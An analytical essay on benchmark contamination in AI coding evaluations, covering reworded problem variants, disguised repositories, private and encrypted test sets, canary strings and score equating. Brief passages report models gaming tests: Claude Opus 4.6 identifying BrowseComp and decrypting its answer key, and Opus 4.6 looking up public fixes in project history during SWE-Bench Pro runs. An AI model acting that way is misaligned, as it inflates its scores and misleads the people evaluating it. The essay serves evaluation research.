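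The main difficulty is finding an unexposed model. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and even the least exposed model in the recitation tests described at the start could reproduce some of it. With an open model, a tester can choose recent seeds the model has not seen and train a second copy on them, as Chen and colleagues did with older problems. With a closed model, the tester can compare two sets of seeds from the same source, one published before the model's training cutoff and one after. The model can't have memorised the later set, so any drop in its score when those problems are reworded is due to the rewording alone. A larger drop on the earlier set suggests memorisation.

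*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses this kind of design to test two models on original and rewritten problems from two LiveCodeBench releases. This design would also help explain the result in *Test of Time*, described earlier, where GPT-4o's score no longer fell at its cutoff after the problems were reworded.

A tester who only wants to rank two models can compare their scores on the variants and ignore the drops. The comparison is fair if the new wording is equally hard for both models and neither benefits from remembering the seed problem.

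### Hard wording, biased authors and familiar algorithms

Two versions of a benchmark may give the same overall score without measuring the same thing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, therefore compare results question by question. They call a variant set faithful if a model that wasn't trained on the originals gets the same questions right and wrong in both versions. They call it resistant if training on the originals doesn't change which variants the model gets right. Leaving the questions unchanged gives perfect fidelity but poor resistance, while replacing mathematics questions with history questions might give good resistance but poor fidelity.

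Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark, including synonyms, paraphrases and translation, with ten models and five benchmarks outside coding. No method was significantly more resistant to contamination than leaving the questions unchanged on all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. Variants may work better for code, since the contaminated models in the DyCodeEval experiment lost their advantage on them. But those models then scored below the clean models, so the variants weren't fully resistant either.

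People can catch some bad wording. In Turbulence, two experienced programmers solved one version of every template from its text alone, which led the researchers to clarify several questions and fix several tests. DyCodeEval's second validation question is a weaker check, because a model that is given the reference solution may overlook what the description leaves out. Variants also inherit faults from their seeds. Spiesberger and colleagues found bugs in the solutions or tests of six of the 427 MBPP problems that DyCodeEval uses, so the tester should audit the seeds first.

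The model that writes the variants may also have an advantage on them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that test sets written by a model favour that model, mainly in machine translation. When the model also graded the answers, the combined bias made each model rank itself first. Coding benchmarks avoid the grading bias by running the programs, but the bias from writing the problems could remain. *Silencer* (2025) traces this bias to several causes, so a single fix is unlikely to remove it.

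In DyCodeEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and validated the variants and was also one of the models tested. In EvoEval, GPT-4 reworded each problem until two of its own solutions agreed, which favours problems that GPT-4 understands. GPT-4 then had the best scores on the difficult and creative problems. It may have been the best model, or it may have benefited from how the problems were selected, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A tester could have models from two developers each write half the variants and check whether the ranking depends on which model wrote them. Using models that are not in the comparison to write the variants would be better still.

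The hardest objection to answer is that a reworded problem can still be solved with the same algorithm. A model that recognises the word-splitting problem behind the blog post can reproduce a memorised solution and pass. Training on semantic duplicates could help it do so, and DyCodeEval's leak experiment didn't test this because it used the original problems. A good score on reworded problems is therefore evidence that a model doesn't depend on exact wording, but it isn't evidence against soft contamination.

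*AlgoBench* (2026) changes the task so that the old algorithm no longer works. It accepts a variant only if it meets four conditions:

- The text is sufficiently different from the seed.
- The description is unambiguous, and a program can check the answer.
- The old solution gives a wrong answer or runs out of time or memory on the new tests.
- A new solution agrees with a slow but reliable program that tries every possibility.

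For example, a program can store running totals to quickly add up any stretch of a list. If the variant lets the numbers change between questions, the stored totals go out of date and the program needs another method. A model that has only memorised the old solution will fail, but so will an unexposed model that doesn't know the other method. Comparison with unexposed models is therefore even more important here than for reworded problems.

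## Making variants of whole repositories

A short programming problem contains everything the model needs, so a tester can disguise it by rewriting a paragraph. In a repository task, the issue is only a small part of what the model reads. A reworded issue about Django still leads to `django/db/models/`, and it usually has to name the functions involved. A model that was trained on the project's code can go straight to the right file, however the tester words the issue.

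Models often open very few files to solve a task. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at most three in 88.0%. Either memory or good searching could explain this. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the repository too.

Chen and colleagues, who ran the staged-hint recall test described earlier, built a tool for this called SchrodingerRepo. It uses a random seed to produce a new version of the repository for each run, so developers can't train on that version in advance.

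### Four ways to disguise a repository

SchrodingerRepo can restate the issue, rename the project's code, reorder it and rewrite it, either separately or all at once.

A language model rewrites the issue by reordering and paraphrasing the text and dropping incidental details. A second model compares the result with the original and has any missing requirements restored.

For renaming, the software collects the names of the project's own classes, functions, modules and files, leaving out names that belong to Python or other libraries. It splits each name into words and gives every word a replacement. In Django, for example, if "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", the class `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and any other name that contains "Query" gets "Ledger" too. Capital letters and underscores follow the original pattern, so a class name still looks like a class name.

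A translator between the model and the repository does the renaming without altering the files on disk. It replaces the names in everything the model reads, including the issue, and changes the names in the model's commands back to the real ones before the commands run.

Reordering moves functions and classes around within a file. Order sometimes matters in Python, since a class has to come after any class it extends, so the software works out which definitions depend on others and picks at random among the orders that still work. For rewriting, a language model changes how the code around the bug is written but keeps its behavior the same, including the bug.

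Reordering and rewriting alter only the working files that the gold patch changes, because altering and testing whole repositories would take too many resources. A tester who copies this design should commit the altered files to the project's history before the run. Otherwise `git status`, which lists changed files, could show the model where the bug is.

### Checking the variant and grading the patch

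Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on each reordered or rewritten repository before any model tried to fix it. They kept a version only if the tests that should already pass still passed and the tests that the gold patch fixes still failed. An engineer reviewed the restated issues, and for each type of change, reviewers also compared a random sample of 100 tasks with the originals.

These checks are good evidence that the variant contains the same bug. But they are only as thorough as the benchmark's tests, and they don't show that the bug is equally hard to find.

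When the model finishes, the software compares the final files with the originals and submits the difference as the patch, using the project's real names. If the model edited a method of `LedgerSuite`, the patch changes the same method of `QuerySet`. If the tool had also reordered the file, the patch includes the new order along with the fix. The standard hidden tests then grade the patch on the original repository.

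A translation error could break a correct fix, for instance if the model invents a name that matches a disguised one. To catch such errors, a tester can translate the gold patch into the disguised names and back, then check that it still passes.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues ran four models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple command-line harness. With all the changes combined, the models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest fall, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but its result isn't comparable with the others because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the most evidence of leakage in the recall test. The table shows the three models that attempted all 500 tasks.

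| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue restated | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Restating the issue made almost no difference. Changing only the names lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four changes together. It also accounts for most of GPT-5.1's fall and 6.4 points of GPT-5.4-mini's 11.2-point fall. Reordering and rewriting might matter more if they covered the whole repository.

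GPT-5.4-mini also read an average of 234,000 input tokens per task on the disguised repositories, about 3.5 times the 66,000 it read on the originals. DeepSeek's increase was similar. Both models took more actions too, and more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the repository. The rest were for editing and testing.

In one Django task, the bug was that a method Django generates, `get_FOO_display()`, overwrote users' own versions of it. With the real names, the model searched for the method's name, soon found the line responsible, and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, the equivalent code used the name `render_%s_label` and was in a folder called `storage_engine/object_models/`. There the model took 217 actions to submit the same patch, after listing folders, searching the source and test files, and setting up a small reproduction of the bug. The limit was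 250, so some models may have failed other tasks because they ran out of actions.

When models are compared, their ranking matters more than how far their scores fall. GPT-5.4-mini leads the older GPT-5.1 by 46.8% to 44.6% on the original tasks but trails it by 35.6% to 36.2% on the variants. One would expect this reversal if the newer model had gained more from exposure to the original tasks. But the gaps are only 11 tasks and three tasks, and the standard error of each is about two percentage points if the models get different results on a fifth of the 500 tasks.

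Repeating the test could also change how the models rank. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same study estimated that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

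Chen and colleagues write that they averaged each result over three runs, with a different disguise each time. However, each of the 15 variant scores in the table equals a whole number of tasks out of 500. Averages of three runs would hardly ever all do that, so the published figures may come from single runs.

The models' settings may also have affected the comparison. Chen and colleagues used default settings, and GPT-5.1's 44.6% is far below the 65.0% that Li and colleagues measured for the older GPT-5 with the same harness. All the models in the table also score well below the leading models on Vals AI's leaderboard, which reach 96% to 97%, and a disguise might affect those models differently.

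### The control with newer tasks

As with short problems, a lower score on the variants is hard to interpret without also testing tasks the model is unlikely to have seen. Chen and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after its release. It scored 17.27% both on the originals and with all four changes. They conclude that the changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

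The control is too small to support that conclusion, and it covers only one model. A score of 17.27% is 19 tasks out of 110, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 25%. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its original score on the old tasks, and the same relative loss on the new ones would be only four or five tasks. If ten of the 110 results changed between the two runs, the net change would have a standard error of about three tasks, so chance could have hidden a loss of four or five.

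The amount of extra work is better evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. The disguise led GPT-5.4-mini to take 76% more actions and read 255% more input tokens on the old tasks, but only 8% and 22% more on the newer ones. The increase was also greater in older and more widely used projects. But the newer tasks come from different projects, which may be easier to search.

Even a much larger control of this kind would not settle what a model loses when a repository is disguised. SWE-rebench includes many projects that are less famous than Django, so a model may know little about them to begin with. If the disguise lowers scores only on famous projects, the model may have lost its memory of particular fixes, or just the use of its general knowledge of how Django is organised. A programmer who knows Django well would also lose the use of that general knowledge.

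A better control would use new issues from SWE-bench's 12 projects. If the disguise lowered scores on these as much as on the old issues, memory of particular fixes could not be the main cause of the drop.

A study of Java has a similar control. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, gave models single functions with bugs, then altered the functions without changing their behaviour. They replaced names with synonyms, for example, and turned `for` loops into `while` loops. On Defects4J, the old bug-repair benchmark, all seven models did worse after the changes, by 4.0 to 16.0 points. They then tested three of the models on bugs from 2023:

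| Model | Newer bugs counted | Original code | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% |

Two of the three models did no worse on the newer bugs, which suggests that exposure contributed to the drops on the old ones. But the samples are very small, and the newer bugs date from around or before the models' cutoffs, so the models may have seen some of them.

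De Koning and colleagues also counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form. A bug that a model fixed once in ten attempts by luck will tend to have a lower success rate in a second round, even if nobody changes the code. This selection exaggerates the falls in success rate, especially for weak models. But it should affect both sets of bugs, so it doesn't easily explain why only the old set showed a consistent fall.

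For the four open models, De Koning and colleagues could measure how predictable the original code was to each model, a rough sign of familiarity. The average fall was largest for the most predictable fifth of the bugs. For three of the models, the fall increased again for the least predictable code, which suggests that the changes also make the task harder where memory is unlikely to help.

### Lost memory or lost meaning

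New names can lower a model's score even if it has memorised nothing, because names are clues to what code does. A programmer who has never used Django can guess from `QuerySet` that the code involves queries, while its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting. Some of SchrodingerRepo's other replacements are closer in meaning, such as "render label" for "get display".

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found evidence of both effects. They removed the meaningful names from Python classes and asked models to summarise the code. GPT-4o recognised one program as a Minesweeper game when it had its original names, but without them it only described updates to a grid line by line. On a set of these classes, GPT-4o's average summary score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while on contest programs, where names are often single letters, it fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.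 This difference suggests that the scores fell because the names had conveyed what the code was for.

To test for memorized answers, Le and colleagues gave programs new inputs that changed the correct output, then asked models to predict it. On LiveCodeBench programs with their original names, GPT-4o predicted the old output in 13 cases. It did so in five cases when the names were made of confusingly similar characters, and in two when the names were misleading. The familiar names had apparently led it to repeat learned answers. DeepSeek-V3 never predicted an old output on these programs, so the effect varies between models.

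Li and colleagues designed their changes to make the tasks harder without changing the behaviour of the SWE-bench Verified repositories. They routed imports through a chain of four extra files, placed similar-looking decoys near the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate data files. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. All the altered repositories had passed their validation tests, so passing such tests doesn't show that a variant is as easy as the original.

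Li and colleagues' changes also affected the models' ranking. Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from fifth place to seventh, losing 26.6 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 12.0 and stayed second. Qwen may have relied more on memory or been worse at following long chains of files.

Renaming seems to hurt models most when they have to search for the relevant code. In De Koning and colleagues' study, the models received the faulty function directly, and renaming alone rarely hurt them. In SchrodingerRepo, they had to find the code in a large repository, and renaming was the most damaging change. A model may need more attempts to find code with unfamiliar names, whether or not it remembers the fix.

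To tell whether renaming lowers a model's score by hiding code it memorized or by making the names less informative, a tester could make two renamed versions of each repository. One would use names that mean the same as the old ones, so `QuerySet` might become `SearchResults`, and the other would use unrelated names, such as `LedgerSuite`. Programmers who don't know the project could check that the first set of names is as clear as the original. If scores fall only with the unrelated names, the cause is probably the loss of meaning. If scores fall with both versions on old issues, but not on new issues from the same projects, the cause is more likely to be memorization.

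### Rewriting issues as chat requests

Some variants leave the repository unchanged and make the issue more realistic. *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) rewrites benchmark issues to resemble the requests developers type to a coding assistant. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealSWE* that this method changes several properties of the text at once, which makes it hard to tell why a score changed.

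Kim and colleagues therefore varied the information and the style separately. In a collection of 718 real requests, 88% stated only the problem, sometimes with a few incidental details such as a link. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro contained so little. They rewrote 381 of the benchmark issues to match the real requests and ran seven models three times on each version. All seven scored lower on the rewritten issues, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and by 6.4 on average.

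A casual style had no significant effect when the request kept all its information, which agrees with the SchrodingerRepo result for restated issues. Missing information did matter. In the four models examined more closely, leaving the desired behaviour out of a bug report lowered the success rate by 8.0 points on average.

The order of the models also changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but the scores in their results table imply a shift of 1.5. MiMo leads by half a point on the realistic requests.

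These variants help a buyer see how models handle ordinary requests. They don't solve contamination, because a model can still recognise a repository from its training data. A vague request could even increase the advantage of a model that has memorised the original fix, much as an unstated test requirement does.

### Scoring a family of variants

With several variants of each task, a tester can report how much a score depends on the version. Honarvar and colleagues did this in their study of security exercises, mentioned in the previous section. They made 24 versions of each of 16 exercises, including the original. Many versions add one change to an earlier version, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that change.

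Thirteen model set-ups each attempted every version five times, which gives 1,040 attempts for each type of change. The table shows the combined results for three types of version.

| Version | Solved | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3% |
| Renamed | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9% |
| Several kinds of useless code added | 64.0% | 58.9–69.2% |

The intervals are about twice as wide as they would be if all 1,040 attempts were independent, which makes sense because attempts at the same exercise tend to have similar results. With only 16 exercises, a different set could still give different figures.

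To rank the models, Honarvar and colleagues compared every pair on each version of each exercise. A model got one point if its average over five runs was higher than the other's, and half a point for a tie. Gemini 3 Pro led with 60.4% of the available points, and 11 of the other 12 set-ups scored between 46% and 57%. This method gives each version equal weight, so one unusually hard version can't dominate the ranking. But a model gets one point whether it solves the exercise in one more run than the other model or in five more, so the ranking doesn't show how large each lead is.

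Repository benchmarks could use the same design to check whether a model's lead holds across different disguises. Running three versions of 500 tasks five times each would take 7,500 attempts per model. At the $1.29 per task that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5, that would cost about $9,700, not counting the extra reading that a disguise causes.

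## Keeping test tasks private

Fresh tasks and disguised repositories are both built from public code. A benchmark's owner can instead withhold the tasks from model developers, or publish them in a form that developers are likely to leave out of training data.

| Method | What it prevents | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly private set | Training on the tasks or tuning towards them | The owner's staff, and every provider that receives the tasks during a test |
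| Public set with a hidden counterpart | Unnoticed tuning towards the public tasks | The owner, who has to run both sets and report both scores |
| Public questions with hidden answers | Copying the answers | Developers, who could work out the answers themselves |
| Encrypted or password-protected files | Accidental collection by web crawlers | Everyone who opens the files |
| Marker strings | Training on marked copies | Developers, who have to filter them out, and anyone who copies the tasks |

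### Encryption and marker strings

In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) recommend putting test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. The password is meant only to stop automatic crawlers, which don't enter passwords. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files. A licence that forbids adaptations should stop people from reposting the tasks in plain text. The scheme depends on developers wanting clean test data, since a developer who wants to cheat can also open the archive.

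Encryption also offers little protection against a model that can search the web during the test. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test as BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and decrypted the answers.

A canary string, or marker string, is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's authors put in every file so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, introduced the idea in 2022. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that the BIG-bench string has since turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce it.

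A model that can write out a benchmark's marker string has almost certainly trained on text that contains it, but that text could be a blog post about benchmarks. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* took the string as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Google has since confirmed that it doesn't filter by marker string and instead looks for the text of benchmark questions. That method can catch copies that lack the string, whereas markers work only if everyone who copies the data keeps the string, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out. But a search for known questions can miss other marked material, such as discussions of a benchmark, so using both filters would be safer.

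Encryption and marker strings don't help much with tasks taken from GitHub. The owner of SWE-bench could encrypt the benchmark's files, but Django's repository would still contain the fixes in plain text. Jacovi and colleagues also advise against using any test item that appears online with its solution, which would rule out every task in SWE-bench. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended password protection and strict filtering by marker string, but it also called for more privately written benchmarks.

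### SWE-Bench Pro's three splits

SWE-Bench Pro combines several of these methods. Deng and colleagues divided its 1,865 tasks into three splits:

| Split | Tasks | Source | Are the tasks public? | Are scores public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | No | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | No | Yes |

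The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter companies from training on the code. The licences did not prevent it completely, since OpenAI found some recall of the public tasks when it questioned models, as described earlier.

The list of fixes used in the held-out split is private, but the fixes themselves are on GitHub. Comparing scores on the public and held-out splits can therefore reveal tuning towards the public tasks, but training on the projects' code could inflate both scores. The code in the commercial split is also private, but a model may still have seen it, because a startup's own engineers may have sent code to an AI assistant.

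Deng and colleagues' first results allow a comparison in which all runs stopped after 50 turns:

| Model | Public split | Commercial split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Turn and cost limits strongly affect scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% in later public runs with Deng and colleagues' more generous settings of 250 turns and no cost limit. Comparing that with its 9.1% on the commercial split would give a drop of almost 34 points, but the drop under the same limits is 8.5 points.

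All six scores fell, but that doesn't show that exposure had inflated the public ones. In their paper, Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of enterprise code, while on their web page they present the lower scores as a more realistic measure of how models handle unseen code. Either could be right, because the codebases differ. On some public projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and on others some models solved more than half. Suppose the success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between the averages for random groups of 11 and 18 projects would then have a standard error of 15 × √(1/11 + 1/18), or about six points, even if both groups came from the same population.

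As with training cutoffs, a tester can reduce this problem by comparing one model's drop with another's. Deng and colleagues' company, Scale AI, has since tested newer models. These four ran in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, on both splits, and the scores are from September 2026:

| Model | Public split | Commercial split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
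| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public tasks and trailed it by 3.7 on the commercial ones, as one would expect if GPT-5.4 had gained more from exposure. But the change of 10.9 points has a standard error of about five if the four scores are independent, and it is the largest of six possible comparisons. The commercial code may also suit Claude better. In 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning led Opus 4.1 on the public tasks and trailed it on the commercial ones. Both models were older than the benchmark, so their developers could not have tuned them towards the published tasks, although the models could have trained on the projects behind those tasks. But that earlier reversal is small enough to be chance.

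Models may also have looked up public fixes during the test. One user of mini-SWE-agent found that Opus 4.6 had exploited the project history in 21% of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The mini-SWE-agent maintainers closed the user's report in March 2026, but Scale AI hasn't said which version it used for these scores.

The held-out split could provide better evidence. Scale AI could compare the gap between public and held-out scores for models that finished training before the benchmark came out in September 2025 with the gap for later models, using the same harness. Any fixed difference in difficulty between the splits would affect both groups, so a wider gap for later models would suggest tuning towards the public tasks. But Scale AI says it won't publish held-out results on its leaderboards.

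### Ten tasks and 640 runs

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark made entirely from private code that the company licensed from businesses, including an events app with over 200,000 users and a service that processes bank statements. In a sample task, a billing system issues every invoice without tax. The model has to make the system charge tax by each business's own method, exempt certain customers and report settled sales to an outside tax service. The instructions omit many of the details, which the model has to find in the code.

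Eight models attempted ten tasks eight times each, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. On the repaired public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues measured 99.1% for Fable 5.1 and 95.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Exposure to the public code could explain part of the difference between the two sets of scores, but so could harder tasks, briefer instructions or faulty tests.

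The 640 runs make the results look more precise than they are. For one model, the standard error of the average score is

√(B/T + W/(T × R)),

where T is the number of tasks, R the number of runs per task, B the variance in success rate between tasks, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. For a score of 38.8%, suppose that success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points. Then B is 0.1225 and W is about 0.115.

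| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 run each | 10 | 15.4 points |
| 10 tasks, 8 runs each | 80 | 11.7 |
| 10 tasks, 1,000 runs each | 10,000 | 11.1 |
| 80 tasks, 1 run each | 80 | 5.4 |

Extra runs measure a model's performance on these ten tasks more precisely, but give little information about how it would do on other tasks. A comparison of two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise. If the difference between their scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference has a standard error of 25/√10, or about eight points. Chance could then easily explain Fable's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, but would be unlikely to explain its 22.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

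### Hidden faults and exposed tasks

With a private benchmark, outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair. On SWE-Bench Pro's public split, OpenAI could estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and CAIS could find and block the ways models looked up fixes. Ordinary users have also reported faults, such as a task from the music server Navidrome in which the instructions require a function to return an empty value but the test requires a value with the ID "1". Nobody outside Scale AI can inspect the commercial tasks like this. The company used the same process to create all three splits, so the commercial one may well have similar faults. Dan and colleagues' repairs cover only the public split.

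The owner of a private test may also have a commercial interest in its results. Revelo's *SWE-Bench-Pro Hard* presents results on 20 coding tasks and, on the same page, offers AI laboratories training data for code generation. Low scores could help sell that data, and training on data that resembled the test would raise a customer's score. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but readers can't rule it out when the tasks are private.

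Running the test also exposes the tasks. Jacovi and colleagues point out that data stops being unseen the first time a tester sends it to a closed model. In a repository task, the model's provider receives the instructions, every file the model opens and its attempted fixes, though not the hidden tests if the grading happens elsewhere. Deng and colleagues did their detailed analysis on the public split to avoid leaking the commercial one. The eight models tested on Real-SWE come from seven developers, so Specific Labs sent its licensed code to many companies unless it hosted some of the models itself.

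A laboratory that tests its own models can keep the tasks in-house, but it controls the training, the test and the announcement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* includes a result on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark of tasks that would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. Ganhotra gives the scores as 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, and objects that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it composed or vetted the benchmark. There are no scores for other developers' models, as heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* notes.

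Readers also can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain could be due to chance. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about six points with 100 tasks and two points with 1,000. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 also included an internal coding evaluation that compared the model only with its predecessor. Such tests may help a laboratory decide whether its new model is better than its old one, but they don't help a buyer choose between models from different laboratories.

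### Custodians, agreements and audits

An independent custodian can hold the tasks and run the tests, and technology can now keep the model's provider from reading the tasks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial with a Gemini Flash Lite model. Google's model ran on outside testers' prompts inside a secure enclave, a computing environment that hides its contents from both sides. The testers were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the organisation AVERI, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

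The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, so the testers had to rely on cryptographic proof that it worked as described. A coding benchmark would be harder to run this way because the repository, tools and hidden tests would also need protection, and keeping them secret would not make badly written tests fairer.

Agreements are simpler. Isaac and colleagues write that promises not to log prompts, backed by contracts, have long protected outside tests. Jacovi and colleagues advise testers not to evaluate any closed model whose provider won't exclude their data from training. OpenAI began offering this exclusion for some API traffic in March 2023, but it did not cover ChatGPT or data OpenAI had already received. A promise to exclude data from training is also weaker than a promise to delete it, and testers can't easily verify either.

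Testers can, however, plant markers to detect leaks. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) suggests putting unique strings in an answer key to reveal when a model has retrieved the key. A tester could also put an invented detail in a private task and later test whether new models can supply it. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, though failure to give one would prove little.

Benchmark owners can let others check old scores by publishing retired tasks, along with the tests and the models' attempts. Scale AI could do this with its held-out tasks, which come from open-source projects. It says it can't release its commercial tasks for legal reasons, and licences for company code may also prevent other owners from publishing theirs. Specific Labs has published the full instructions for a sample Real-SWE task but has kept the codebase private.

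An outside auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and review a random sample of the tasks that can never become public. Dan and colleagues' engineers needed two hours per task, so reviewing 50 of the 276 commercial tasks would take about 100 hours. If 30% of the sample were faulty, the estimate for all 276 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The owner could also publish the number of tasks that no model has solved. Each of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired set was solved by at least one leading model, which shows that every task is solvable, but not that its tests reject wrong answers.

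## Putting models of different dates on one scale

New tasks protect a comparison from contamination, but they may be easier or harder than the tasks they replace, so a tester can't directly compare scores from the two sets. Suppose an old model scored 40% on a benchmark's January tasks and a new model scores 50% on its June tasks. The tester then runs the old model on the June tasks, and it scores 48%. The new model therefore leads by two points on the same tasks, and the other eight points of the original gap arose because the June tasks were easier.

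Equating means adjusting scores from test sets of different difficulty so they can be compared. It is a substitute for running both models on the same tasks, which is what the tester did here.

### Rerunning the old model

A rerun needs no adjustment as long as the new tasks are clean for every model. The tester should use the same harness for both models, even if the old model's January score came from a different harness. Otherwise, an improvement in the harness will look like an improvement in the model.

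The cost of running a model is moderate. In *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues put the average run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. A bigger obstacle is that developers withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can run them on new tasks.

### Linking through anchor models

An anchor is a task or model that appears in two test rounds and links their scores. Suppose an old model scored 40% in January and is no longer available, but three other models attempted both the January and June tasks. They scored 30%, 42% and 54% in January and 39%, 50% and 61% in June. Their average gain is eight points, so the tester estimates that the old model would have scored 48% in June.

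This works because the three gains are nearly equal. If they differ, the tester can fit the line new score = a + b × old score. A slope b of 1 means changing the tasks shifted every model's score by the same amount. A steeper slope means the new tasks spread the models' scores further apart.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted such a line to two versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Seven models had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. Because the interval excludes 1, converting between versions by adding a constant on that scale would have been wrong. But with seven models,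 a slope can be reliably distinguished from 1 only if it differs by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models with similar scores and noise, or fewer if the tester chose models from across the range of scores.

The same change of tasks can also look like a stretch on one scale and a simple shift on another. For six models on two versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Costa found a slope of 1.31 on plain percentages but 0.98 on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

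### FrontierCode before and after its replacement

One coding example is FrontierCode, a benchmark owned by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark grades patches with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by the projects' maintainers, and a patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. On 27 October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1 and gave scores for eight models on both versions.

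| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
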